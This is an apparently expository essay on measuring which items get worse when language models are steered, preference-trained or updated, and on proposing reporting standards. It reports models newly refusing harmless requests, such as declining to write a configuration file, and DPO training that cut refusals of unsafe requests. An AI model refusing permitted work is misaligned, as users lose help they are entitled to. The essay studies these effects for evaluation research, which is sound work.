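
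Torop and colleagues detect such vectors without generating any text. They steer one head and reverse the vector's sign if later heads respond as if the trait were absent. This correction improved Inference-Time Intervention in 27 of 30 experiments, on three models and five traits, by between 0.9% and 138%. They measure average effects over questions, so a corrected vector could still worsen results on some questions.

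The remaining option is to steer more strongly. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts barely responded to steering at normal strengths. The paper also calls these prompts anti-steerable, but they don't necessarily move the wrong way, so its figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones. At λ = 8 nearly all of them responded, but the model's text often became incoherent or went off topic. Measuring only logits would therefore show fewer failures even though the answers got worse.

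The same paper reports how often steering moved prompts in the right direction. For each of five datasets, the best vector did so for only 66% to 77% of prompts. In four of the five, that vector came from a different dataset, and in two of those four the cosine similarity between the two datasets was negative. Picking the best of several vectors after seeing the results inflates these percentages somewhat. It is also odd that the most reliable vector for one behaviour was often made for another, which suggests that these vectors capture more than the behaviours they are named after.

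### Preference training and the missing control

Preference training changes the model permanently. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then train the language model, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

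In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted the answers that preference training makes worse. They noted that very little alignment research had studied such losses, as opposed to losses on general knowledge tests. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on good answers, then gave it preference training, and compared the two models' answers to the same prompts. A prompt is a negative flip if the preference-trained model's answer is worse than the fine-tuned model's. This definition is looser than the one used for updates because an answer doesn't have to go from pass to fail, so an excellent answer that becomes a very good one also counts.

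Three graders judged the answers. A reward model scored each answer separately, and a drop counted if it exceeded 0.1. Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and GPT-4 Turbo compared the two answers directly, and a loss counted only if the judge reached the same verdict in two runs. These are the results for UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers to varied requests. The last column is half of the decided comparisons:

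| Training | Grader | Worse | Better | Undecided | Half of decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward model | 37.7% | 50.2% | 12.1% | 44% |
| PPO | Llama 3 | 25.8% | 32.1% | 42.1% | 29% |
| PPO | GPT-4 Turbo | 26.5% | 32.2% | 41.3% | 29% |
| DPO | Reward model | 55.9% | 39.9% | 4.2% | 48% |
| DPO | Llama 3 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 38.3% | 31% |
| DPO | GPT-4 Turbo | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.7% | 38% |

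Whether PPO really damaged the model's behaviour on 37.7% of prompts depends on how the models produced their answers.

Suppose the models sampled their words at random. If the original model answered every prompt twice, the second set of answers should lose half of the decided comparisons, which is 44% of all comparisons when 12.1% are undecided. The trained model lost only 37.7%, so under this assumption its losses would not be evidence that training made any prompt worse, though they wouldn't show that training was harmless either. As with shuffling one run per version, only the balance between gains and losses is informative.

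If the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, the original model would give practically the same answer twice and would not lose when compared with itself. All of the 37.7% would then come from the training.

Zhu and colleagues don't say which of the two they used. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, lists greedy decoding as the default. That makes the second case plausible, but researchers often change this setting.

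Even with greedy decoding, the figure would not measure damage. Almost any training changes a word near the start of an answer, which then changes the rest of the text. If the new answer is as good as the old one, it will still score lower about half the time, as with the summaries from Llama 1 and Llama 2. The right comparison is a model trained for equally long on neutral data. The study has neither that nor a rerun of the original.

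The margin of 0.1 was supposed to keep out noise, but it is too small to do much. McAleavey's method for young patients can be used to estimate the size of the changes. If they follow a normal curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, 50.2% of the curve lies above 0.1 and 37.7% below −0.1, so

(0.1 − *m*)/*s* = −0.005

(−0.1 − *m*)/*s* = −0.313

This gives a standard deviation of *s* = 0.65 and a margin of *m* = 0.10, which is less than a sixth of *s*. Raising the margin to one standard deviation would reduce the negative flips from 37.7% to about 12%.

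Whether the average rose or fell also depends on the grader. After DPO, the reward model's grades showed many more losses than gains on UltraFeedback, while Llama 3's showed many more gains. GPT-4 Turbo's showed slightly more losses, but it graded only 100 prompts per dataset, so its percentages could easily be off by nine points. Anyone quoting a negative flip rate from this study therefore needs to name the grader.

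Zhu and colleagues then try to prevent the losses by adding a training penalty only on examples where the model has fallen behind the original. The share of worse answers fell in all 22 combinations of dataset, training method and grader, and the share of better answers rose in 19 of them. For PPO on UltraFeedback, graded by the reward model, the share of worse answers fell by 4.1 points and the share of better answers rose by 4.1 points, so the gross change stayed at 87.9%. This would be expected if the method simply trains a better model. The clearest sign of selective protection comes from DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, where both shares fell. Graded by GPT-4 Turbo, worse answers went from 32.2% to 28.3% and better answers from 50.0% to 44.1%, but with only 100 prompts this could be chance.

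The study's more convincing evidence of harm comes from its ordinary benchmarks. PPO raised the model's average score on six of them from 60.5 to 60.7, but this average combined a 4.5-point rise on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, with a 5.3-point fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DPO lowered the six-benchmark average by only 1.9 points, but the GSM8K score fell from 39.9% to 5.5%. Reporting the six scores separately is enough to show a fall that large, without counting items.

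### Training that removed refusals

Preference training can also reduce the behaviour it is meant to increase. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests more often, but both refused less often. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma (2 billion). It fell by similar amounts on requests held back from training.

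These averages put bounds on the number of items that got worse. If each model gave one response to each request before the intervention and one after, then between 41% and 67% of the requests must have gone from refused to answered for Llama, and between 26% and 45% for Gemma.

The cause lies in what DPO rewards. It requires only that the preferred answer gain on the rejected one, and both can become less likely in the process. Here is an invented example in which both answers in the training pair are refusals:

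| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 60% | 30% |
| Rejected refusal | 30% | 3% |
| Harmful answer | 10% | 67% |

Training made the preferred refusal ten times as likely as the rejected one, up from twice as likely, so it succeeded by its own measure. But the chance of any refusal fell from 90% to 33%. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement.

Pairs like this were common in their experiment. They had each model write two answers to every request and marked refusals as preferable. Both models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of requests. In those cases, a separate model picked the better refusal. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of the other refusal, even though it was acceptable.

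The effect is clearest with single words. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama 3 to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and words such as "No" and "Never" became more likely. The two words in each pair mean nearly the same thing, so the difference between them mostly reflects something other than their shared meaning, and training pushes the model in the direction of that difference.

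The same reasoning tells a developer which training pairs to distrust. Before each word of an answer, the model computes a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues add up these lists over each answer and calculate

similarity score = (preferred sum · rejected sum) − (preferred sum · preferred sum)

where the dot multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. To test it, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs taken from five levels of the score. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell. Two simpler measures of similarity, one of which compares the wording of the answers, didn't predict this.

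When trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised refusals as intended. Training on so little data would probably do less damage anyway, but that alone wouldn't raise refusals. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answer also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less. FlipGuard's penalty for DPO is a selective version of this term that applies only when the probability of the preferred answer has dropped below its starting value. By that criterion, a "negative flip" during DPO training is the same event as likelihood displacement.

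DPO didn't reduce refusals when human raters had labelled training answers from a varied set of models. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, where a shift towards other good answers does no harm.

Developers can easily miss the problem if they monitor the wrong score. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) trained a model on HH-RLHF and tracked two scores as it moved further from its starting point. The model kept getting better at favouring the preferred answer in pairs it had not seen, but its win rate, meaning how often its own answers beat the starting model's, peaked and then declined. A developer who used the first score to decide when to stop would have trained past the best model. In a run that used a reward model instead of DPO, the reward model's score and the win rate rose together throughout the range tested. DPO did better than that run while the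 model was still close to its starting point, so the finding supports stopping DPO earlier or checking the model's own answers during training.

### Harmless requests that a model starts to refuse

The losses described so far are on requests where the training was meant to improve the model's responses. A safety intervention can also make a model refuse harmless requests it used to answer, which a test of only harmful requests will not detect.

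In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks for a configuration file for Mosquitto, a program that passes messages between household devices. The original model writes one. After DPO, the model apologises that it cannot provide configuration files directly, then suggests some settings. After PPO, it gives a general installation guide. Both responses would be worse for a user who wanted the file, but an evaluator who searched for refusals would find only the DPO response. The original model's file let any device connect without a password, however, so a security specialist might not call that answer the best of the three.

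Another of their examples is weaker. The user asks whether Viktor Yanukovych, the former president of Ukraine, was really pro-Russian, and why. Zhu and colleagues count the PPO model's answer as evasive, but it opens with the same "Yes" as the original. The two answers differ mainly in how soon they give reasons. In a Chinese dataset about values, the losses they describe are also vaguer answers. When asked what use there is in studying ancient scripts, the original model mentions skills and careers, while the trained models talk about the benefits to culture and society. None of these answers would count as a loss under a strict test for refusals.

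For outright refusals, the number of losses can sometimes be worked out quite precisely from published averages. Claude Fable 5.1 refused no benign requests without the claude.ai system prompt, so the 0.34% it refused with the system prompt are all new losses. The UpSafe°C comparison gives only a range. Ordinary fine-tuning raised full refusals of harmless prompts by 13.65 points, so it caused new refusals on at least 13.65% of the prompts. The share could be as high as the final refusal rate, 39.88%, if the model also stopped refusing every prompt it had refused before.

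Even an exact refusal rate doesn't show how refusals are spread across requests. A rate of about one in 300 could mean that the model always refuses one particular request and never refuses the other 299, or that it refuses each of the 300 requests once in 300 tries. A user can get past the second kind of refusal by asking again, but the first kind shuts out everyone with that request, and those users may well have something in common, such as a medical job. Distinguishing the two cases requires running each request repeatedly.

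Small tests will often miss such refusals. At a refusal rate of 0.34%, a test of 300 benign requests with one answer each has a 36% chance of finding none.

### Prompts and long conversations

The effects of prompts are harder to follow from item to item when each item is a whole conversation. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, studied teacher-training simulations in which a language model plays a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Over a long conversation, the model tends to drift out of the role. They tested three remedies: repeating the full description of the student, giving a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, and having a separate model write an instruction about the particular behaviours that have drifted.

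The study covers 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, with four models and two levels of ADHD. Every fourth turn, four models rated the student on 18 symptoms. Compared with no intervention, repeating the description reduced the estimated rate of drift by 35% to 38%, the reminder by 22% to 27% and the specific instructions by 87%.

The untreated group makes these averages much more trustworthy than a comparison of scores before and after each remedy. In some conditions, the researchers intervened only when the ratings showed enough drift, so regression to the mean alone would make the next ratings look better. The 87% still needs some caution because the model that writes the specific instructions is given the ratings on all 18 symptoms, and the same ratings then measure its success. Its instructions may partly improve the ratings without improving the performance.

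Leins and colleagues can't tell from this design whether a remedy made a particular conversation worse, because each conversation was in only one group. They could still count the conversations in each group that drifted beyond some threshold. But with 25 conversations per condition for each model and level of ADHD, they could detect only differences of roughly 35 to 40 percentage points or more.

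Researchers can save a simulated conversation halfway and continue it more than once, which they can't do with a patient. If they stop a conversation at turn 8, continue it 20 times with the reminder and 20 times without, and rate the endings, all 40 continuations share the same first eight turns. A difference between the two sets would therefore show whether the reminder helped or harmed that conversation. Anthropic's behavioural audits, in which an investigator model improvises about two sessions per scenario, could use the same method. The investigator would improvise the opening once, and the old and new models would each continue from there many times.

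## When is the average enough?

Suppose that the items in a test are a fair sample of what users ask, and that every failure costs the same. If an item's pass probability is *p* before an intervention and *q* after it, the expected cost of each use rises by

cost of one failure × average of (*p* − *q*)

The harm prevented is the drop in the average score times a constant. The number of items that got worse doesn't enter the formula. An intervention that fixes 20 items and breaks 18 prevents exactly as much harm as one that fixes two and breaks none, so a developer has no reason to prefer either.

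The statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023) make the same argument about medicine in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. They reject as "dangerously misguided" a proposal that doctors should consider how many patients a treatment harms, meaning those who would have recovered only without it. In one of their examples, 49% of patients recover with the treatment and 21% without it. No rule that uses the same information gives a higher recovery rate than treating everyone. The treatment may harm up to 21% of patients, but nobody can identify them in advance, and withholding it for their sake would lead to fewer recoveries overall.

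The average also takes far fewer answers to measure. If 10% of items flip between two versions, an evaluator needs about 1,950 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point fall in the average, which is 3,900 answers at one per item and version. Finding out which of those items fell from a pass probability of 0.5 to 0.3 takes about 90 times as many answers.

However, estimating the total gross change takes only two runs of each version, and repeated runs also make the average more precise. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. If the evaluator treats the scores as independent, two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by 11 points before the gap is significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. An evaluator who wants a precise average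 from a small test will therefore already have much of the data needed to examine individual items.

Counting losses can also cause false alarms. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 questions at temperature 0. In the second run, the model failed 163 questions that it had passed in the first. The average barely moved, because the model also passed 168 questions that it had previously failed.

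### A test for small changes in the average

The right test for such data dates from 1947 and bears the name of its inventor, Quinn McNemar. It ignores the items on which both versions get the same result. If the two versions are equally good, each remaining item is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so the losses should behave like heads in a series of coin tosses. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided form, which gives the chance of at least that many heads. These are some of their results for models stored or run in cheaper number formats:

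| Model and change | Lost | Gained | Items that flipped | Fall in average (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rerun | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit model | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit working memory | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit working memory | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 |

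The second and third rows have almost the same gross change, but only the third shows a clear fall in the average, of 0.79 points. The fall is clear because the items are paired, which gives the difference a standard error of 0.19 points. If an evaluator treated the two averages as independent, the standard error would be 0.44 points, and the fall could easily be due to chance.

Kübler and colleagues conclude from results like the last row that their tests can confidently detect falls of 0.3%. That claim is a bit too strong. They tested 13 altered models in their main experiments, and if none had got worse, there would still be a 28% chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.025. The test would also miss a true fall of 0.3 points on the 70B model about a third of the time.

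They also argue that flips are a poor warning sign because they happen even when nothing has changed, which leaves no principled null hypothesis. But their own reruns provide one. The 8B model lost at most about 340 questions when it was rerun or moved to other software or hardware, whereas the 8-bit model lost 1,095, so the 8-bit format clearly changed more answers than noise does. It is harder to say whether it made those items worse, because many of the flips may be near-ties that users who get sampled answers would hardly notice. McNemar's test can't settle this because it only checks whether losses outnumber gains.

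An evaluator who runs each item several times should not count each run as a separate item. Suppose a model gives the same answers every time, and an update loses six items and gains four. The p-value is 0.38. If the evaluator repeats the test 100 times and enters 600 losses and 400 gains, the p-value drops below one in a billion, though the repeats have added no information. Kübler and colleagues instead average the runs for each item and randomly reverse the sign of each item's change, to see how large the average change would be by chance.

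A paired test still needs enough items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates how many a test would need to detect the gap it reports 80% of the time:

items needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the item differences / gap²

On four public tests of five open models, 11 of 40 comparisons had too few items to detect the gap between models reliably. These included every gap of up to 2 points and none above 5 points. Among the top ten models on one MMLU-Pro leaderboard, the test was too small for four of the nine gaps between neighbours. This standard is stricter than ordinary statistical significance, since one of those four gaps has a p-value of 0.007. For a safety test of 300 prompts on which 10% of the results flip, the formula gives a smallest detectable change of about 5 points, so an unchanged average on a test of that size is weak evidence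 that nothing got worse, even on average.

### When some losses cost more than others

When some failures do more harm than others, an evaluator can still use an average, weighting each item by how often it comes up and how much harm a failure on it does. Unequal harm alone is therefore no reason to count losses. But it can be hard to choose the weights and to get enough data on the items that matter most.

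Suppose an update fixes 30 formatting errors on a test of 2,000 items, but the model now gives instructions for making a nerve agent on two prompts. The average rises by 1.4 points, a clear improvement under McNemar's test. Weighting the nerve-agent prompts 100 times as heavily makes the average fall, but if the test has 20 of them, they carry about half of the total weight and largely determine the result. Counting losses doesn't capture the severity either, since the count is only two losses against 30 gains. Failures this severe need to be reported separately and measured with many more runs.

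Rare, severe failures also need their own test items. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip, because these use compute without helping to detect a fall in the average. On MMLU-Pro, this removed almost half the questions and kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit compression. On a safety test, however, the items that never flip include requests the model always refuses, and a rare, severe failure would appear among those requests.

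An average can also hide losses in one domain. When Kübler and colleagues stored the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in 8 bits and kept its calculations in 16, the model lost 577 questions and gained 549, a difference well within chance. On the science test GPQA alone, it lost 17 and gained 4. Their "max drop" test takes the worst of the six benchmarks and corrects for having picked it, which gives a p-value of 0.014. They tested 13 altered models, so one result like this could still be luck.

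Reporting an average for each domain can be enough if somebody has already labelled the domains. But if nobody has labelled the questions about elderly patients, for example, the evaluator has to read the lost items to notice that many of them concern elderly patients.

Concentrated differences also break the assumption that items are interchangeable. The models ranked fourth and fifth on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 433 independent questions would be enough to detect. But much of it came from a few of the 14 subjects. Kotawala corrects for this by multiplying the number of items needed by

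1 + (questions per subject − 1) × correlation within subjects

With 859 questions per subject and a correlation of 0.036, the test would need 13,621 questions, but it has 12,032. For predicting how the two models compare on other subjects, they provide about as much information as 380 independent questions. Someone who cares only about these 14 subjects doesn't need the correction for correlation.

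### People who relied on the old behaviour

If people rely on what a model used to do, a new failure can outweigh an equal improvement. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* tested this with paid online workers, who used advice from an AI system that was right 80% of the time to decide whether objects were defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for checking the object themselves. They could learn which kinds of object the system got wrong.

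A worker who had learned this perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. After 75 objects, the researchers updated the system to be right 85% of the time. If all its errors now fell on objects that the worker had learned to trust it on, a worker who kept the old habit would average only 0.2 cents. In the experiment, teams did worse with a more accurate system that made new kinds of error than with no update. An equally accurate system without new errors helped them. Performance settled again once workers had relearned when to trust the system, so part of the harm came from the transition, and a warning might have reduced it. The result also depends on the payments, since an error lost four times as much as a success earned.

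Developers can train a model to avoid such losses, but if they reward the new model for imitating the old one, it also learns the old mistakes. The same paper therefore penalises only errors on examples that the old model got right. On data about reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, a small penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but a large one reduced it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) improved this trade-off by around 20% on average by fitting the penalty to individual users. With a language model, the penalty would also protect items that the old model passed only by luck, unless the developer first ran each item several times.

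A developer who thinks losses matter more than gains has to decide how much more. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) treats the average as the special case in which harm gets no extra weight. In Xu and Wu's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the averages rose on all three tests, and reliable gains outnumbered reliable losses by 1.4 to 1 on instruction following, 1.6 to 1 on knowledge and 2.8 to 1 on mathematics. If gains and losses were of similar size, a developer who gave losses double weight would accept the change in mathematics and reject the other two.

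### Is a lost item like a harmed patient?

A patient harmed by therapy has a grievance even if the same therapy helped ten others, because their recovery does nothing for that patient. A prompt can't have a grievance, so if a model stops solving one algebra problem and starts solving another, the change matters only to someone who needed one of them solved. A prompt the model no longer handles well matters morally when it represents people or a situation that will recur, such as speakers of a language with little web text, nurses who ask about lethal doses, or a company that sends the same prompt thousands of times a day.

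The claim has limits even in medicine. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) argues that if "first, do no harm" means giving a due standard of care, a treatment can meet it even when some patients would have done better on another. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) says that it is often unrealistic to demand that a policy for a whole population harm nobody, and that harm is always relative to some reference policy. For a model update, the natural reference is the previous version, but a user who arrived after the update never depended on that version.

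Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, use a deliberately absurd example to show how extra weight on losses can go wrong. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. The second is obviously better. But if the two outcomes are independent, there is a 5/42 chance that the player would survive the first gun and die from the second, and a 6/42 chance of the reverse. Someone who counts a death caused as twice as important as a life saved gets

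6/42 − 2 × 5/42 = −4/42

and keeps the more dangerous gun.

They then replace the guns with two antidotes for a deadly snakebite. One fails in the one-sixth of patients with a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the one-seventh with a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as before, but now switching kills particular people whom the first antidote would have saved. Giving extra weight to losses is at least defensible here, but not with the guns, where switching improves everyone's chances.

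An evaluator who sees only one answer per item from each version of a language model can't tell these two cases apart. Suppose an update raises the pass probability of every item from 5/6 to 6/7. About 12% of the items will still go from pass to fail by chance. An evaluator who weights losses twice as heavily as gains would then reject the update, even though it improved every item. Only items whose pass probability has fallen resemble the snakebite patients, and finding them takes repeated runs.

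Some real declines may still be reasonable to treat as chance. In another example from Gelman and Mikhaeil, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. The losses fall on specific people, but the two groups don't differ in any way that matters, so it could make sense to treat the losses as random. Similarly, if an update makes a model fail one wording of a question and pass another, a user's result depends on which wording they happen to use, and the average over wordings describes their risk. But if the model now fails every wording, everyone who asks that question is worse off.

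Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend extra weight on harm by moving the gun example to a courtroom. Suppose 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest if released, and 6/7 would avoid it under cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes it for 12%. A judge might reasonably reject bail despite its better average, because coercion by the state needs a stronger justification. Koch et al. also prove that such preferences are coherent if they cover what would have happened under each alternative as well as what did happen. The proof answers the objection that these preferences are irrational, but it doesn't establish how much extra weight a developer should give to losses.

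A simple rule based on counts can also lead in circles. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invented three options for treating tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of the patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. Yet no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for at least two thirds. The same can happen with successive versions of a model. Here are the pass probabilities of three versions on three items:

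| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Version 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Version 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Each version beats the one before it on two items out of three, and version 1 also beats version 3 on two out of three. A developer who releases any update that improves more items than it worsens could therefore cycle through these versions forever without raising the average. This can happen because the rule doesn't account for the size of each change. In this table, every step raises two items by 0.3 and lowers one by 0.6.

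### Can anyone know which individuals lost out?

As with psychotherapy, a clinical trial can't show how many patients a treatment harmed. It gives the distribution of outcomes in each group but not, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, which treated outcome belongs with which untreated one. Suppose bad outcomes fall from 30% without treatment to 20% with it. These two accounts both fit:

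| | Harmed | Helped | Bad either way | Good either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible harmed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Most possible harmed | 20% | 30% | 0% | 50% |

So does anything in between. These limits are called Fréchet bounds. The upper bound works like the limit that two average scores put on the number of lost items, and the lower bound is the rise in bad outcomes, or zero if there was no rise.

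Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that even unlimited data can't establish the exact share of patients harmed unless the outcome is certain in one of the two conditions. Shahn and Madigan (2025) note in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* that estimating this share takes stronger assumptions than estimating an average effect. Kallus still argues that the share matters, for fairness and for an organisation's reputation, and that a change with zero average effect can do harm.

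Information about the patients can narrow the bounds. Suppose half the patients are men, whose bad outcomes fall from 40% to 10%, and half are women, whose bad outcomes rise from 20% to 30%. The overall figures are still 30% and 20%, but now the treatment must have harmed at least 10% of the women, or 5% of all patients. Treating only the men would reduce bad outcomes to 15% overall, compared with 20% if everyone is treated. Dawid and Senn would agree with this choice, since their rule uses the average among patients with the same known characteristics. A model developer could likewise improve the average by sending a recognisable kind of request to the old version if the new one handles it worse.

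With a language model, an evaluator doesn't need bounds on how many items got worse, because repeated runs with and without the intervention give both pass probabilities for each item. Dawid and Senn's objection that nobody can observe an individual's treatment effect therefore doesn't apply to models. Their ethical argument still applies, because knowing which items got worse doesn't make it right to reject a change that prevents more harm than it causes.

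Rerunning the evaluation on one trained model can't show which losses come from the training method, because training with another random seed might have spared some of the lost items and lost others. Before training, chance partly determines which items will get worse. Once the developer releases the model, the losses are fixed and every user faces the same ones. A developer who is choosing a training method should therefore look at the average over several training runs and at the items that get worse in most of them. A developer who is deciding whether to release a finished model also has to look at the items that this particular model lost.

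## What should an evaluation report about items that got worse?

Guidance on evaluating language models deals mostly with averages. Medicine has more detailed rules for reporting harm, but even those rules don't require a count of the patients who got worse.

### What existing guidance covers

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is a good starting point. Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and a standard error with every score, and calculating the standard error from the item-by-item differences when two models are tested on the same questions. Related questions, such as several about the same text, need a further correction. On the reading test DROP, the standard error was 1.34 points with this correction and 0.44 without it.

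All of this concerns the average, but readers can sometimes work out the losses from the figures Miller wants published. In one invented example, two models score 63.0% and 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics problems, and their scores have a correlation of 0.50. If each model answered once, the variance of the differences is

0.233 + 0.226 − 2 × 0.50 × 0.2295 = 0.2296

Adding the squared change in the average (0.025²) gives the gross change, which is 23% of the problems. The net change is 2.5%, so the better model gains about 13% of the problems and loses about 10%, or roughly 510 problems that the other model solves. The table does not show these losses, and without reruns nobody can tell how many of them are noise.

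(According to Kotawala, paired tests need a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than Miller's "unpaired" formula. But Miller's formula already allows for pairing, so the saving is relative to ignoring the pairs, not to following Miller's advice.)

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. To estimate this broader accuracy, they recommend mixed models, which describe each answer in terms of the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. Mixed models also separate differences between questions from variation in the answers to the same question. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes two tasks on which language models averaged about 83%. Their answers to the same question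 varied less for questions about tables than for logic questions, so a rerun should produce fewer flips on the table questions.

Both kinds of accuracy are still averages. The simplest mixed model can't even represent a mixture of gains and losses:

log-odds of a pass = ability of the version + easiness of the item

If the new version has more ability, every item's pass probability rises, so an evaluator who wants to find items that got worse has to add a term for each combination of version and item. Xu and Wu note the same limitation in an earlier study of 18 GPT models.

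NIST has also drafted broader advice, which it opened for public comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, 2026). The draft suggests that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". A group at Princeton University responded with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which asked NIST to add the severity of failures and the variation between runs on each task. That variation shows whether a model always fails on the same tasks. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover the interpretation of results or tests of how a model tends to behave, which include most alignment evaluations.

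Medical journals use a checklist called CONSORT for clinical trials. Its rules on harms, updated in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023), are stricter than anything comparable for language models. Under these rules, researchers should define harms before the trial, state how many patients each figure covers, report zeros, and give absolute as well as relative effects. For example, patients on the diabetes drug albiglutide had 0.56 times the risk of severe low blood sugar, but the absolute rates were 0.7% with the drug and 1.2% without it. Junqueira and colleagues also advise against leaving out harms that fall below a threshold, such as 5% of participants, and against calling a treatment "safe".

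*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) moved the rules on harms into the main checklist and added an item on where readers can get individual patients' data. But CONSORT is designed for comparing groups, and no item specifically requires a count of patients who got worse on the outcome the treatment was meant to improve. A report on a trial of therapy for depression could therefore meet the checklist without stating how many patients ended up more depressed.

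### A proposed standard

No official body has adopted the standard proposed below. It combines Miller's paired comparison, CONSORT's rules on harms, and the controls described earlier.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Average change, with a paired interval | It measures the total benefit if all failures cost the same. |
| Gross losses and gains | The average depends only on the difference between them. |
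| The same counts for a rerun control and a sham intervention | Noise and incidental changes also produce losses. |
| The excess over each control | It shows how much change the controls can't explain. |
| Share of items reliably worse and reliably better, with the test and the minimum effect | A count means little without the rule that produced it. |
| Share of items inconclusive | With too few runs, an evaluator will find few reliable losses even if there are many. |
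| Size of the worst losses, estimated on fresh runs | A share treats a drop of 0.2 like a drop of 0.9, and choosing the worst items exaggerates their losses. |
| Results for groups fixed in advance, with every new severe failure listed | Losses matter more if they fall on the same people, and groups chosen afterwards may only reflect noise. |
| Number of training seeds, with results for each | One trained model can't show what a training method usually does. |
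| Item-level results | Readers can then apply their own thresholds and weights. |

A reasonable default for measuring the share of items that got reliably worse is the exact test with false-discovery control and a minimum drop of 0.2, as Xu and Wu used. Evaluators should also show how the share changes at other thresholds. For the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on instruction following, Xu and Wu found that 9.0% of prompts got worse at a minimum drop of 0.10 or 0.15, 8.3% at 0.20 and 7.3% at 0.25. The first two thresholds give the same result because 50 runs are too few for the test to detect most drops that small.

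An evaluation should report the number of items in each group beside that group's result. In the same update, the average score on graduate-level knowledge rose, but the military science score fell from 54.5% to 27.0%. That subject had only four questions, so the fall is very weak evidence about military science in general.

Evaluators should also run the model at the temperature users get. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions. Lowering the temperature can also exaggerate losses. If an item has two possible answers and its pass probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45, at temperature 0 it goes from always passing to always failing.

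### What each budget can support

Not every evaluator can afford 50 runs per item, so the proposal has three levels:

| Runs per item and condition | What the results can support | What they can't support |
|---|---|---|
| One | The average change, with raw losses and gains | Any statement about how many losses are real |
| About 10 | The excess over the controls, and very large losses on single items | A reliable list of the items that got worse |
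| 50 or more | The share reliably worse, and the size of the worst losses | Small rises in rare failures |

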